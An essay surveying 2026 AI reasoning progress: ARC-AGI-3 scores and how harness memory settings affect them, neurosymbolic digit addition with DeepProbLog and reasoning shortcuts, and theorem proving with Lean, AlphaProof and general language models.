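Winning a level didn't always help either. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The error happened not to matter there, but the next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

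ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept switching to others. In Copycat's terms, Opus behaved as if its temperature fell too soon, and GPT-5.5 as if its temperature never fell. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5 didn't normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use a special mode to get it to describe what it was doing.

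### From below 1% to 100%

Scores rose slowly until July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on July 9. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. It also completed five public games that no model had finished before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning retained |
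|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. ARC Prize also uses a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal reports the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 81.2% for Fable 5.2, from the December 4 results. ARC Prize's results table also has 100% for GPT-6.2, but lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't specify a harness. It has the standard scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but its figures for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their adapter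 scores. The 97.72% for Fable 5.2 is therefore probably an adapter score too. That would make Fable 5.2 the best model on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra the best with an adapter.

Specialised systems did almost as well as the best general models on the standard harness. The research company Tufa Labs won the contest for offline, open-source entries with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. They played a different set of private games, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those in the table.

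The better models also played differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating games into algebra and writing equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote a game's rules as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. This is close to what Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82. Astra had no logic engine attached, so a language model can apparently adopt some of a symbolic system's methods by itself. But the shorthand lacks a proof checker's guarantees, so Astra could still have made mistakes in following its own rules.

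### What a model keeps between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score mostly to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier replies but had to work out the reasons for them again. Patel's coding assistant similarly undid improvements after losing the reasons for them.

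OpenAI ran the model again with two settings changed. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material when the context filled up instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

Both runs used the same weights, so the improvement can't have come from a more capable network. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered more. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The score rose almost fivefold, from 7.8% to 38.3%, but OpenAI's title says the scores tripled, so the two increases probably come from different games or conditions.

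ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence because they compare the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model thinks before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
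| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More effort raised the score by 24 points on the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The extra effort seems to have partly made up for forgetting, and medium effort was enough once Astra kept its earlier reasoning. More effort also cost less, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

Other kinds of memory help too. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University built a harness that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. Their work won first place in the contest's 2026 paper track, according to Faisal.

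Much of the apparent inability to learn a new game was therefore caused by how the test was run. Poor memory was not the only problem, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol still missed more than 60% of the available score with its reasoning retained, while Astra, a newer model, missed almost none. The games are also short, with successful human attempts taking a median of about eight minutes, so the results provide little evidence about learning that has to last for months, which may require changes to the model's weights.

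### Which harnesses are fair

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper requires that a system not be specially prepared for the test. This rules out a model trained on the public games or on a large number of imitations, as well as a harness with strategies written by someone who knows what the games are like. The paper argues that a score achieved with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

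The paper supports the rule with an experiment on the Duke harness, which the researchers developed using only three public games. On an unseen variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another unseen game, it scored 0% with or without it. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grids and control a game. But the harness helped with only some games, so an average score would have depended heavily on which games the test included.

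One entrant in a 2026 milestone contest had similar trouble predicting what would work. ARC Prize reported that the entrant's best run came with all the program's extra components turned off, and that tests on the public games had not reliably predicted scores on the leaderboard.

Retaining reasoning and summarising old context seem to satisfy Chollet's rule, because they are ordinary settings that a developer might use for any long task and contain no hints about puzzle games. Comparing companies is harder, because each one stores reasoning in its own way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that provider-specific settings would make the comparison unfair. It also raises the possibility that the official setup used an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's already had. If so, part of the gap between 7.8% for GPT-5.6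 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 may have come from the interface. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra, is probably the best solution, since the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions and the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get.

### Practice on similar games

A model may also have practised on similar material during training, as had probably already happened with the grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those colours match the numbers in ARC's files, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well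 represented in Gemini's training.

The same objection came up when Opus 5 jumped to 30.2%, and The Decoder notes that its gains were narrower on Witness, a private test. This could be because some of the improvement came from practice with ARC's format. But Witness may also be harder, or depend on abilities that improved less. One more private test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

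Scores on the public games are even weaker evidence. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three harnesses with self-reported scores of 99% or more on these games. One made the model write each game's rules as a Python program and use it to plan moves. Another allowed a real move only after the proposed rules could reproduce everything seen so far. These are sensible general methods, but in April ARC Prize had scored 95.3% with a harness containing as much human knowledge of the games as possible. A high public score could therefore come from general methods or from built-in knowledge of the games.

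A simple strategy can score well even on private games. The winning entry in a 2025 trial contest used a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It explored as much as it could, sometimes came across a winning sequence, and scored 12.58% on three private games. That was much higher than the leading language models scored at launch, though on fewer games, and most people would not say the entry understood the rules.

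A high score would still have value if a model had practiced on similar games. The human testers had presumably played video games before, and a habit of testing one key at a time is useful well beyond ARC-AGI-3. But practice matters for Chollet's definition, because *E* includes all relevant experience, while the score counts only moves made during the test. Two models with the same score could have needed very different amounts of practice, and developers don't publish enough about their training for anyone to calculate the difference.

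### Is Astra an AGI?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test designed to measure how far AI still is from that standard, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By this definition, Astra might seem to be an AGI.

ARC Prize disagrees. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 a limited test in closed environments, and that in its view a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. The definition covers any human skill, and the games test only a small part of that. They have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no time limit on moves. Astra's trouble with precise movements in RoboDojo, the robotics benchmark, is a direct counterexample if physical skills count.

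Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than people on average, but it cost far more per game. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. The human testers received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, and they completed about nine games per session, so each game cost at most about $21. Prices may fall quickly, so cost is a weaker objection than the narrow range of skills.

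### The invention gap

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Creating new ideas is close to the "true creativity" that Hassabis wants. It will be harder to score than a game, because a program can check whether a player has won but can't easily check whether an idea was new to the model or came from its training text.

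The organisers believe that leading models can already work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. One of their examples is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026. If Claude contributed new ideas to that proof, the invention gap may be smaller than the name implies. The ideas could also have come from Alpöge, or from an unusually thorough search through known methods, and ARC-AGI-4 will need a way to distinguish these cases.

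## Joining neural perception to logical rules in digit addition

A language model usually receives an ARC puzzle as rows of numbers, so someone has already turned the picture into symbols. A system that starts from a photograph or a handwritten page has to do this itself before it can apply any rules. In 1990 Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for.

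Digit addition is a small version of the problem of joining neural perception to logical rules. A system sees images of two digits, such as a 3 and a 5, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. During training it is given only their sum, 8, and it must learn to recognize each digit from such sums.

### Why perception and logic don't fit together easily

A neural network that reads digits gives each possible digit a probability. For a badly written 1, it might give 0.8 to "1" and 0.2 to "2". A logic program needs definite symbols, so it can add 1 and 2 but has no rule for adding a digit that is probably 1 to a digit that is probably 2.

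Passing only the most probable digit to the program works once the network recognizes digits reliably, but it blocks training. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would change the loss. If the probability of "1" rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the program still receives a 1 and the sum stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the network can't improve.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) kept the probabilities throughout the logical reasoning. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The programmer writes a rule that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows digit A, Y shows digit B, and Z is A + B. A neural network supplies the probability that an image shows each possible digit. The network only has to learn what the digits look like, because the programmer's rule handles the addition.

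### Adding up the possibilities

The program calculates the probability of a sum *s* by adding up all the ways to reach it:

*P*(sum = *s*) = Σ *P*(first = *i*) × *P*(second = *s* − *i*)

Suppose the first image is a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 2 with probability 0.2, while the second is a 1 with probability 0.3 and a 2 with probability 0.7. The sum is 3 if the digits are 1 and 2 (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or 2 and 1 (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), so the probability that the sum is 3 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

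If the correct sum is 3, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. The formula contains only additions and multiplications, so its gradient is easy to calculate. A small increase in *P*(first = 1) raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.7 times as much, compared with only 0.3 times for the same increase in *P*(first = 2). Training therefore pushes the network towards classifying the first image as a 1. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the probabilities back to the network's weights.

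The step can also be understood as updating a belief. Of the 0.62, 0.56 comes from cases in which the first digit is 1, so learning that the sum is 3 raises the probability of a 1 from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) proves that training the network to match these updated probabilities gives the same gradient as the standard method, without having to pass any gradient through the logic. For a system trained to add 100-digit numbers, this cut the training time from 36 minutes to 8.5 and the peak memory from 90.6 GB to 35.5 GB.

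The system is much less accurate when it ignores less likely combinations of digits. In one variant, Seibt and colleagues treated the most probable combination as certain instead of giving it a probability such as 0.90. Accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 93% to an average of 33% and varied widely between runs, probably because the network often failed to correct its early mistakes.

### What the rule contributes

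Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that chose between the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned much faster and reached a higher accuracy within a few thousand training steps. The longer version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), explains that the ordinary network has to handle 100 combinations of digits, whereas DeepProbLog's network has to recognise only ten digits. A better ordinary network, which processed each image separately before combining them, came closer to DeepProbLog's performance but did not match it.

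The rule also helps with longer problems. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program and no further training. In another experiment, the researchers wrote a sorting program but had a network learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 perfectly, because the program specified how to repeat the swaps.

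Networks trained this way do learn to recognise digits. In *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a newer system recognised about 97% of digits after training with only sums as labels. It got 94.2% of single-digit sums right, compared with 92.2% for DeepProbLog. The newer system's two figures are consistent, since both digits normally have to be right and 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.94.

Reading errors build up in longer numbers. If a network reads 99% of digits correctly, the chance that it reads every digit of two *N*-digit numbers correctly is 0.99^(2*N*). The results of Seibt and colleagues are close to this:

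| Digits in each number | All digits right at 99% each | Accuracy of the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| 15 | 74.0% | 74.9% |
| 100 | 13.4% | 9.2% |

A system can therefore follow the rules of addition perfectly and still get most long sums wrong.

### The cost of considering every combination

Two *N*-digit numbers have 10^(2*N*) possible combinations of digits, or 100 for single-digit numbers and 100 million for four-digit numbers. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared steps, but building the circuit can take too long. In tests reported in *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), DeepProbLog handled two-digit numbers but ran out of time on three-digit ones.

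Their own method fixes one digit at a time and checks whether the outcome is already settled, which lets it discard many combinations at once. For example, if two two-digit numbers must add up to 63 and the method tries 8 and 4 as their last digits, the total would end in 2, so it can reject all 100 choices for the other two digits without trying them. Even so, the exact calculation took 0.03 seconds per training example for two-digit numbers, 0.48 seconds for three-digit numbers and 6.1 seconds for four-digit numbers, and it exceeded the time limit for eight-digit numbers.

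An approximate version stops early and gives a range for the probability. If it has found combinations with a total probability of 0.5 that give the right sum, and others with a total of 0.3 that don't, the true probability must be between 0.5 and 0.7. This version could train on eight-digit numbers at about two seconds per example. Its average accuracy was 72%, but this varied a lot between runs.

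A much better solution for addition is to add column by column, as children learn to do at school. Each column passes only a carry of 0 or 1 to the next, so a column has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. Two 100-digit numbers therefore require about 20,000 combinations in total instead of 10^200. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes recent systems that use carries in this way. Addition has a similarly simple structure in the method of Seibt and colleagues, so they could train on 100-digit numbers with an exact calculation.

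Other problems are harder to divide up. In one version of Sudoku, a system has to judge whether a grid of 81 handwritten digits follows the rules. Each digit belongs to a row, a column and a block, so there is no simple order for processing them, and there are 10^81 possible grids. The exact method of Valentin and colleagues ran out of time, even with a network already trained to read digits. Their approximate method was right 75.7% of the time. An ordinary image network scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

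Checking a Sudoku takes little computation once the digits are known. Applying the rules while every digit is uncertain takes much more, and is mainly necessary when a network must learn to read digits from the final answers alone. With handwritten digits, developers could avoid most of this computation by training on labelled images, which are plentiful. The method is more useful when labels for the intermediate steps are expensive.

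### Right sums from wrong digits

A network can also give the right answers while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. But it would read 4 + 2 as 3 + 4 and answer 7 instead of 6.

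There are ten ways to read the first pair of digits and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit the training data and only one is correct. Adding the example 4 + 2 = 6 would leave six. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 as well would leave only the correct one, since the image of the 4 must then be read as 4 and the other digits follow from it. The full MNIST task includes pairs of identical digits, so a network that reads each image separately can get every sum right only by reading every digit correctly, which explains how networks can learn to read digits from sums.

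More data doesn't always help. Suppose a self-driving car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still make the right decision every time, even if its training covers every combination of the two. However, it will explain some stops by reporting a red light that isn't there. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

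Joining the network to the rules in a different way doesn't help much either. One alternative to DeepProbLog turns the rules into a penalty during training. Another replaces true and false with degrees of truth, which changes the 0.62 in the earlier example to about 0.59 because its usual formula for "or" subtracts the product of the two possibilities from their sum. A third finds the nearest reading that gives the right sum and trains the network on it as if it were a label. These methods differ when the network is uncertain, but a network that is certain of a wrong reading with the right sum satisfies all of them.

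In an earlier paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), Marconato's group trained DeepProbLog on two tasks in succession. The model learned the right meanings on the first task but quickly lost them on the second, even though it kept rehearsing examples from the first. Its accuracy on the training and rehearsal examples stayed high because it had found wrong meanings that worked for both tasks. This is harder to notice than ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which the score on the old task falls.

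### Removing the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) identified four conditions behind shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The conditions concern the rules, the training data, the training objective and the kinds of mapping the network can learn. Most remedies change at least one of these.

Labels are the most direct remedy. In the example with 60 readings, labelling one 4 and one 3 would determine all four digits. Labelling pedestrians and traffic lights in thousands of driving scenes costs much more. A second task can also help. If the network also had to get the products right, only four of the 60 readings would remain, because each pair could only be correct or swapped.

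*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) automates part of this work. A solver searches for every reading that satisfies the rules, and a second algorithm adds constraints to eliminate the wrong ones. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In the example, 4 and 5 never appear with 2 or 3, so the network can misread each pair independently. The search is guaranteed to be correct, but it requires someone who can state the intended meanings and the constraints precisely.

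*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler shortcut, in which a network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a car that must brake for pedestrians would comply with the rule if it never detected any. This shortcut is most likely when there are few labels and the rules provide most of the training signal.

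Developers can also try to expose the ambiguity, rather than remove it, by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. If the networks produce the same sums but label the digits differently, the training data does not determine what the symbols mean. Preventing shortcuts without a lot of labelling is still an open problem, according to Marconato and colleagues.

### Learning the connection from images and text

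Current multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, don't need a programmer to connect perception to rules. They usually convert patches of an image into lists of numbers, which the network processes together with the text. The network learns how images and text relate by training on many images and their descriptions. This probably prevents some shortcuts, because the word "pedestrian" appears with pictures of pedestrians in many situations that have nothing to do with stopping a car. But the model can still misread a particular picture.

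In 2025, models were much better at visual puzzles when the puzzles were described in words. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on text versions of a visual reasoning test than on the original images. With the text, the models did better than most people. *AIs ranked by IQ* describes how its author made a text version of a 35-question test after noticing that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. The descriptions had to be precise enough for a clever blind person to draw the puzzles.

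Khoja and Hiscott conclude that perception was probably the main weakness. The comparison may overstate this, because describing a puzzle requires choosing which shapes and features to mention, and that choice can be part of solving it. Familiarity also affects scores on public tests. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, o3 scored 136 on a public IQ test but only 116 on unpublished questions.

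Their other evidence comes from ARC. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the engineer anokas enlarged puzzles by duplicating every row and column, which left the logic unchanged but made each grid four times as big. OpenAI's o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions of 39 puzzles it had just solved. Some of the drop may have been chance, since o1-mini had solved only 39 of 57 puzzles it had reportedly solved before, but chance is very unlikely to explain most of it. By contrast, grid size hardly affects people's success on ARC puzzles.

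The model received these grids as text, so the difficulty wasn't visual in the usual sense. In the enlarged puzzles, two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart in the text, and the model must also write a long answer without losing its place. Even o3 sometimes seemed to have the right idea but left out a row. The ConceptARC study by Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), is better evidence about images, because the rules the models gave for pictures were often better than their answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that puzzles like ARC combine perception with reasoning, so a low score can make a model's reasoning look worse than it is.

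By 2026 at least one leading vision model had closed the gap with text-only models. In Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), the top ten models on an IQ test were all text-only, and the vision version of GPT-4o scored 63. In Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026), the vision version of GPT 5.4 Pro shared first place with a score of 145. Other models were still behind. Petrova's *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (2026) reports on a study in which commercial and open-source models were strong at verbal reasoning but weak on visual and numerical puzzles. Their weakness with numbers suggests that vision was not the only problem.

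Large ARC grids are no longer much of an obstacle either, since the best general models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. A narrow system can also do fairly well by treating the grids as pictures. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026), a vision network trained only on ARC data solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about as many as an average person.

A multimodal model can use strict rules by passing what it reads to a calculator or a proof checker. The calculator can't correct a 4 that the model has misread as a 9, and no gradient passes back through it to improve the reading. Reinforcement learning can still train the model by rewarding correct final answers. Valentin and colleagues tested this on a task in which a network described the edge, shape and texture of a leaf and a fixed set of rules identified the plant. Reinforcement learning reached 79.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 80.8% from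 exact calculation, but the task had only 120 possible descriptions. On a 9-by-9 Sudoku, random readings almost never produce a valid grid, so the model would have very few successes to learn from.

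## Proving theorems with a language model and a proof checker

Adding digits is easy once a system has read them, but the reasoning in advanced mathematics is hard because a proof may have thousands of steps and one wrong step can invalidate it. Mathematics is therefore a good test of whether strict reasoning needs a system designed to combine neural and symbolic parts.

The leading mathematical AI systems of 2024 combined a language model with a symbolic program. Two years later, general-purpose language models were solving famous open problems, often with a symbolic program called a proof checker involved at some stage. The checker might have helped search for the proof, supplied the reward during training, or only checked the finished result.

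### Adding a point to a triangle

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, solves competition problems in plane geometry. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as a loop:

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the known facts until it can derive nothing new.
2. If it has not reached the conclusion, a language model proposes a new point.
3. The engine adds the point to the diagram and starts deriving again.

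Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. The engine has a rule that two triangles with three pairs of equal sides have equal angles, but the diagram contains only one triangle, so the engine has nothing to compare and gets stuck. The language model then proposes *M*, the midpoint of *BC*. Now *BM* = *CM*, *AB* = *AC*, and the triangles *ABM* and *ACM* share the side *AM*. By the rule, their matching angles are equal, including those at *B* and *C*.

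An engine that could compare *ABC* with its own mirror image, *ACB*, would not need the midpoint, so whether a problem needs a new point depends partly on the engine's rules. Harder problems may need several new points, and there is no limit to the points one could add.

Few human proofs exist in a form the engine can use, so DeepMind made its own training data. The engine alternated between deriving facts and adding random points, then traced each result back to the smallest set of steps that produced it. Sometimes those steps used a point that the result didn't mention, and the language model learned to propose such points.

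*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. The second version had a stronger language model, at least ten times as much training data, a faster engine and a richer language for describing problems, so the improvement didn't come from the language model alone.

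The language model may not have been necessary. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) replaced it with hand-written rules for choosing points. When the engine gets stuck, the program tries different constructions and runs the engine again on each. Simple rules and many attempts were enough for gold-medal-level results in Olympiad geometry, even though proposing a point looks like the creative part of the work.

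### How Lean checks a proof

AlphaGeometry's engine works only on geometry, but Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, can express proofs in almost any branch of mathematics. No mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck", and Lean addresses it.

In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. A proof that *A* implies *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. A small piece of software called the kernel checks that the program does what the theorem requires. Since everything else depends on the kernel, programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

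People usually write Lean proofs in small steps. Suppose *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, and the goal is to show that *a* + *b* is twice some whole number. The next step has to name that number. If the writer tries *m* + *n*, the remaining goal is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which simple algebra proves. If the writer tries *mn*, Lean accepts the step, but the remaining goal is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*, which is false for most values of *m* and *n* and so can't be proved. Lean only checks whether a step is valid, so the writer has to work out which valid step is useful.

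### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents in full DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trains a network to choose useful proof steps. Given the current goal, the network suggests what to try next and estimates how promising each position is. A search program explores the more promising branches further, while Lean carries out each step and returns whatever remains to be proved.

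The system needed far more practice problems than mathematicians had written in Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a language model turned about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem often still makes a usable exercise, because Lean can check a proof of the altered statement just as strictly.

Training then used reinforcement learning, as DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems had. When the search found a proof that Lean accepted, the network was trained to make similar steps more likely. Because Lean checked the proofs, no person had to grade them, and persuasive but invalid arguments received no reward.

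When a problem was hard, AlphaProof also trained on variants of it. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that AlphaProof generated millions of similar problems and learned from its attempts to solve them. For an inequality about any list of numbers, for example, useful variants might cover lists of two or three numbers, or a weaker inequality. Contest entrants used similar test-time training on ARC puzzles.

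Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad, reaching the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think completely solved five of six Olympiad problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. It was a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. OpenAI also reached gold with a general-purpose model, scoring 35 out of 42, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

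The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that the formal approach was slower because AlphaProof had to prove a known theorem from scratch if Lean's library did not contain it, while a mathematician can cite the theorem in one line. Oum expected the approach to get faster as the library grew.

The formal approach improved quickly. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its coding agent, Aleph, had proved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems stated formally. The previous summer, the best systems had solved less than 2% of them.

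The 2025 medals show that a model can find Olympiad proofs without using a symbolic program in the search. Symbolic programs may still have played a part in training, since developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and neither Google nor OpenAI has published a full account of its method. One commenter in the forum discussion *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* became suspicious because OpenAI stressed so often how general its model was.

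### From contests to open problems

Research problems lack the known solutions that competition problems have, and their answers take an expert longer to check than the few minutes needed to mark a competition answer. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By autumn, models could often write the version of a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, themselves.

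In August OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Astra found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. The tokens used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000.

For other results too, the model found the argument before Lean checked it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and formalisation and checking took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. For a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, OpenAI's models finished a proof in ordinary language on September 9 and the Lean version on October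 16, according to dates quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computation per solution. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

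OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mowshowitz notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean would have caught the sign error, because the faulty step would not have followed from the one before it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to Retraction Watch.

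### A new code for unique games

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network of points. Each point gets one of *k* colours, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a program can find one easily. It picks a colour for one point and follows the links, which determine the colours of all the points connected to it. If the result breaks a rule, the program tries another colour for the first point.

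The difficulty comes when it may be possible to obey only nearly all the rules. For any small numbers *ε* and *δ*, the conjecture states that with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish these two cases:

- Some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the rules.
- No colouring obeys more than a fraction *δ* of them.

It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

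Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, gave a three-hour talk on the proof. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) summarises the talk. Earlier attempts relied on two known codes, which are ways of writing information so that a few spot checks can detect errors. Both codes had limitations that blocked a complete proof. The model discovered a new code, based on trees, that avoids those limitations.

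Like the midpoint of *BC*, the new code was not in the problem, but adding it made the rest of the proof possible. A program can make a lot of progress by trying midpoints and intersections, but nobody had a short list of codes to try. OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof, and Lean could confirm that the new code worked, but it could not supply the idea for the code. As far as the public record shows, that idea came from the language model.

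### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed.

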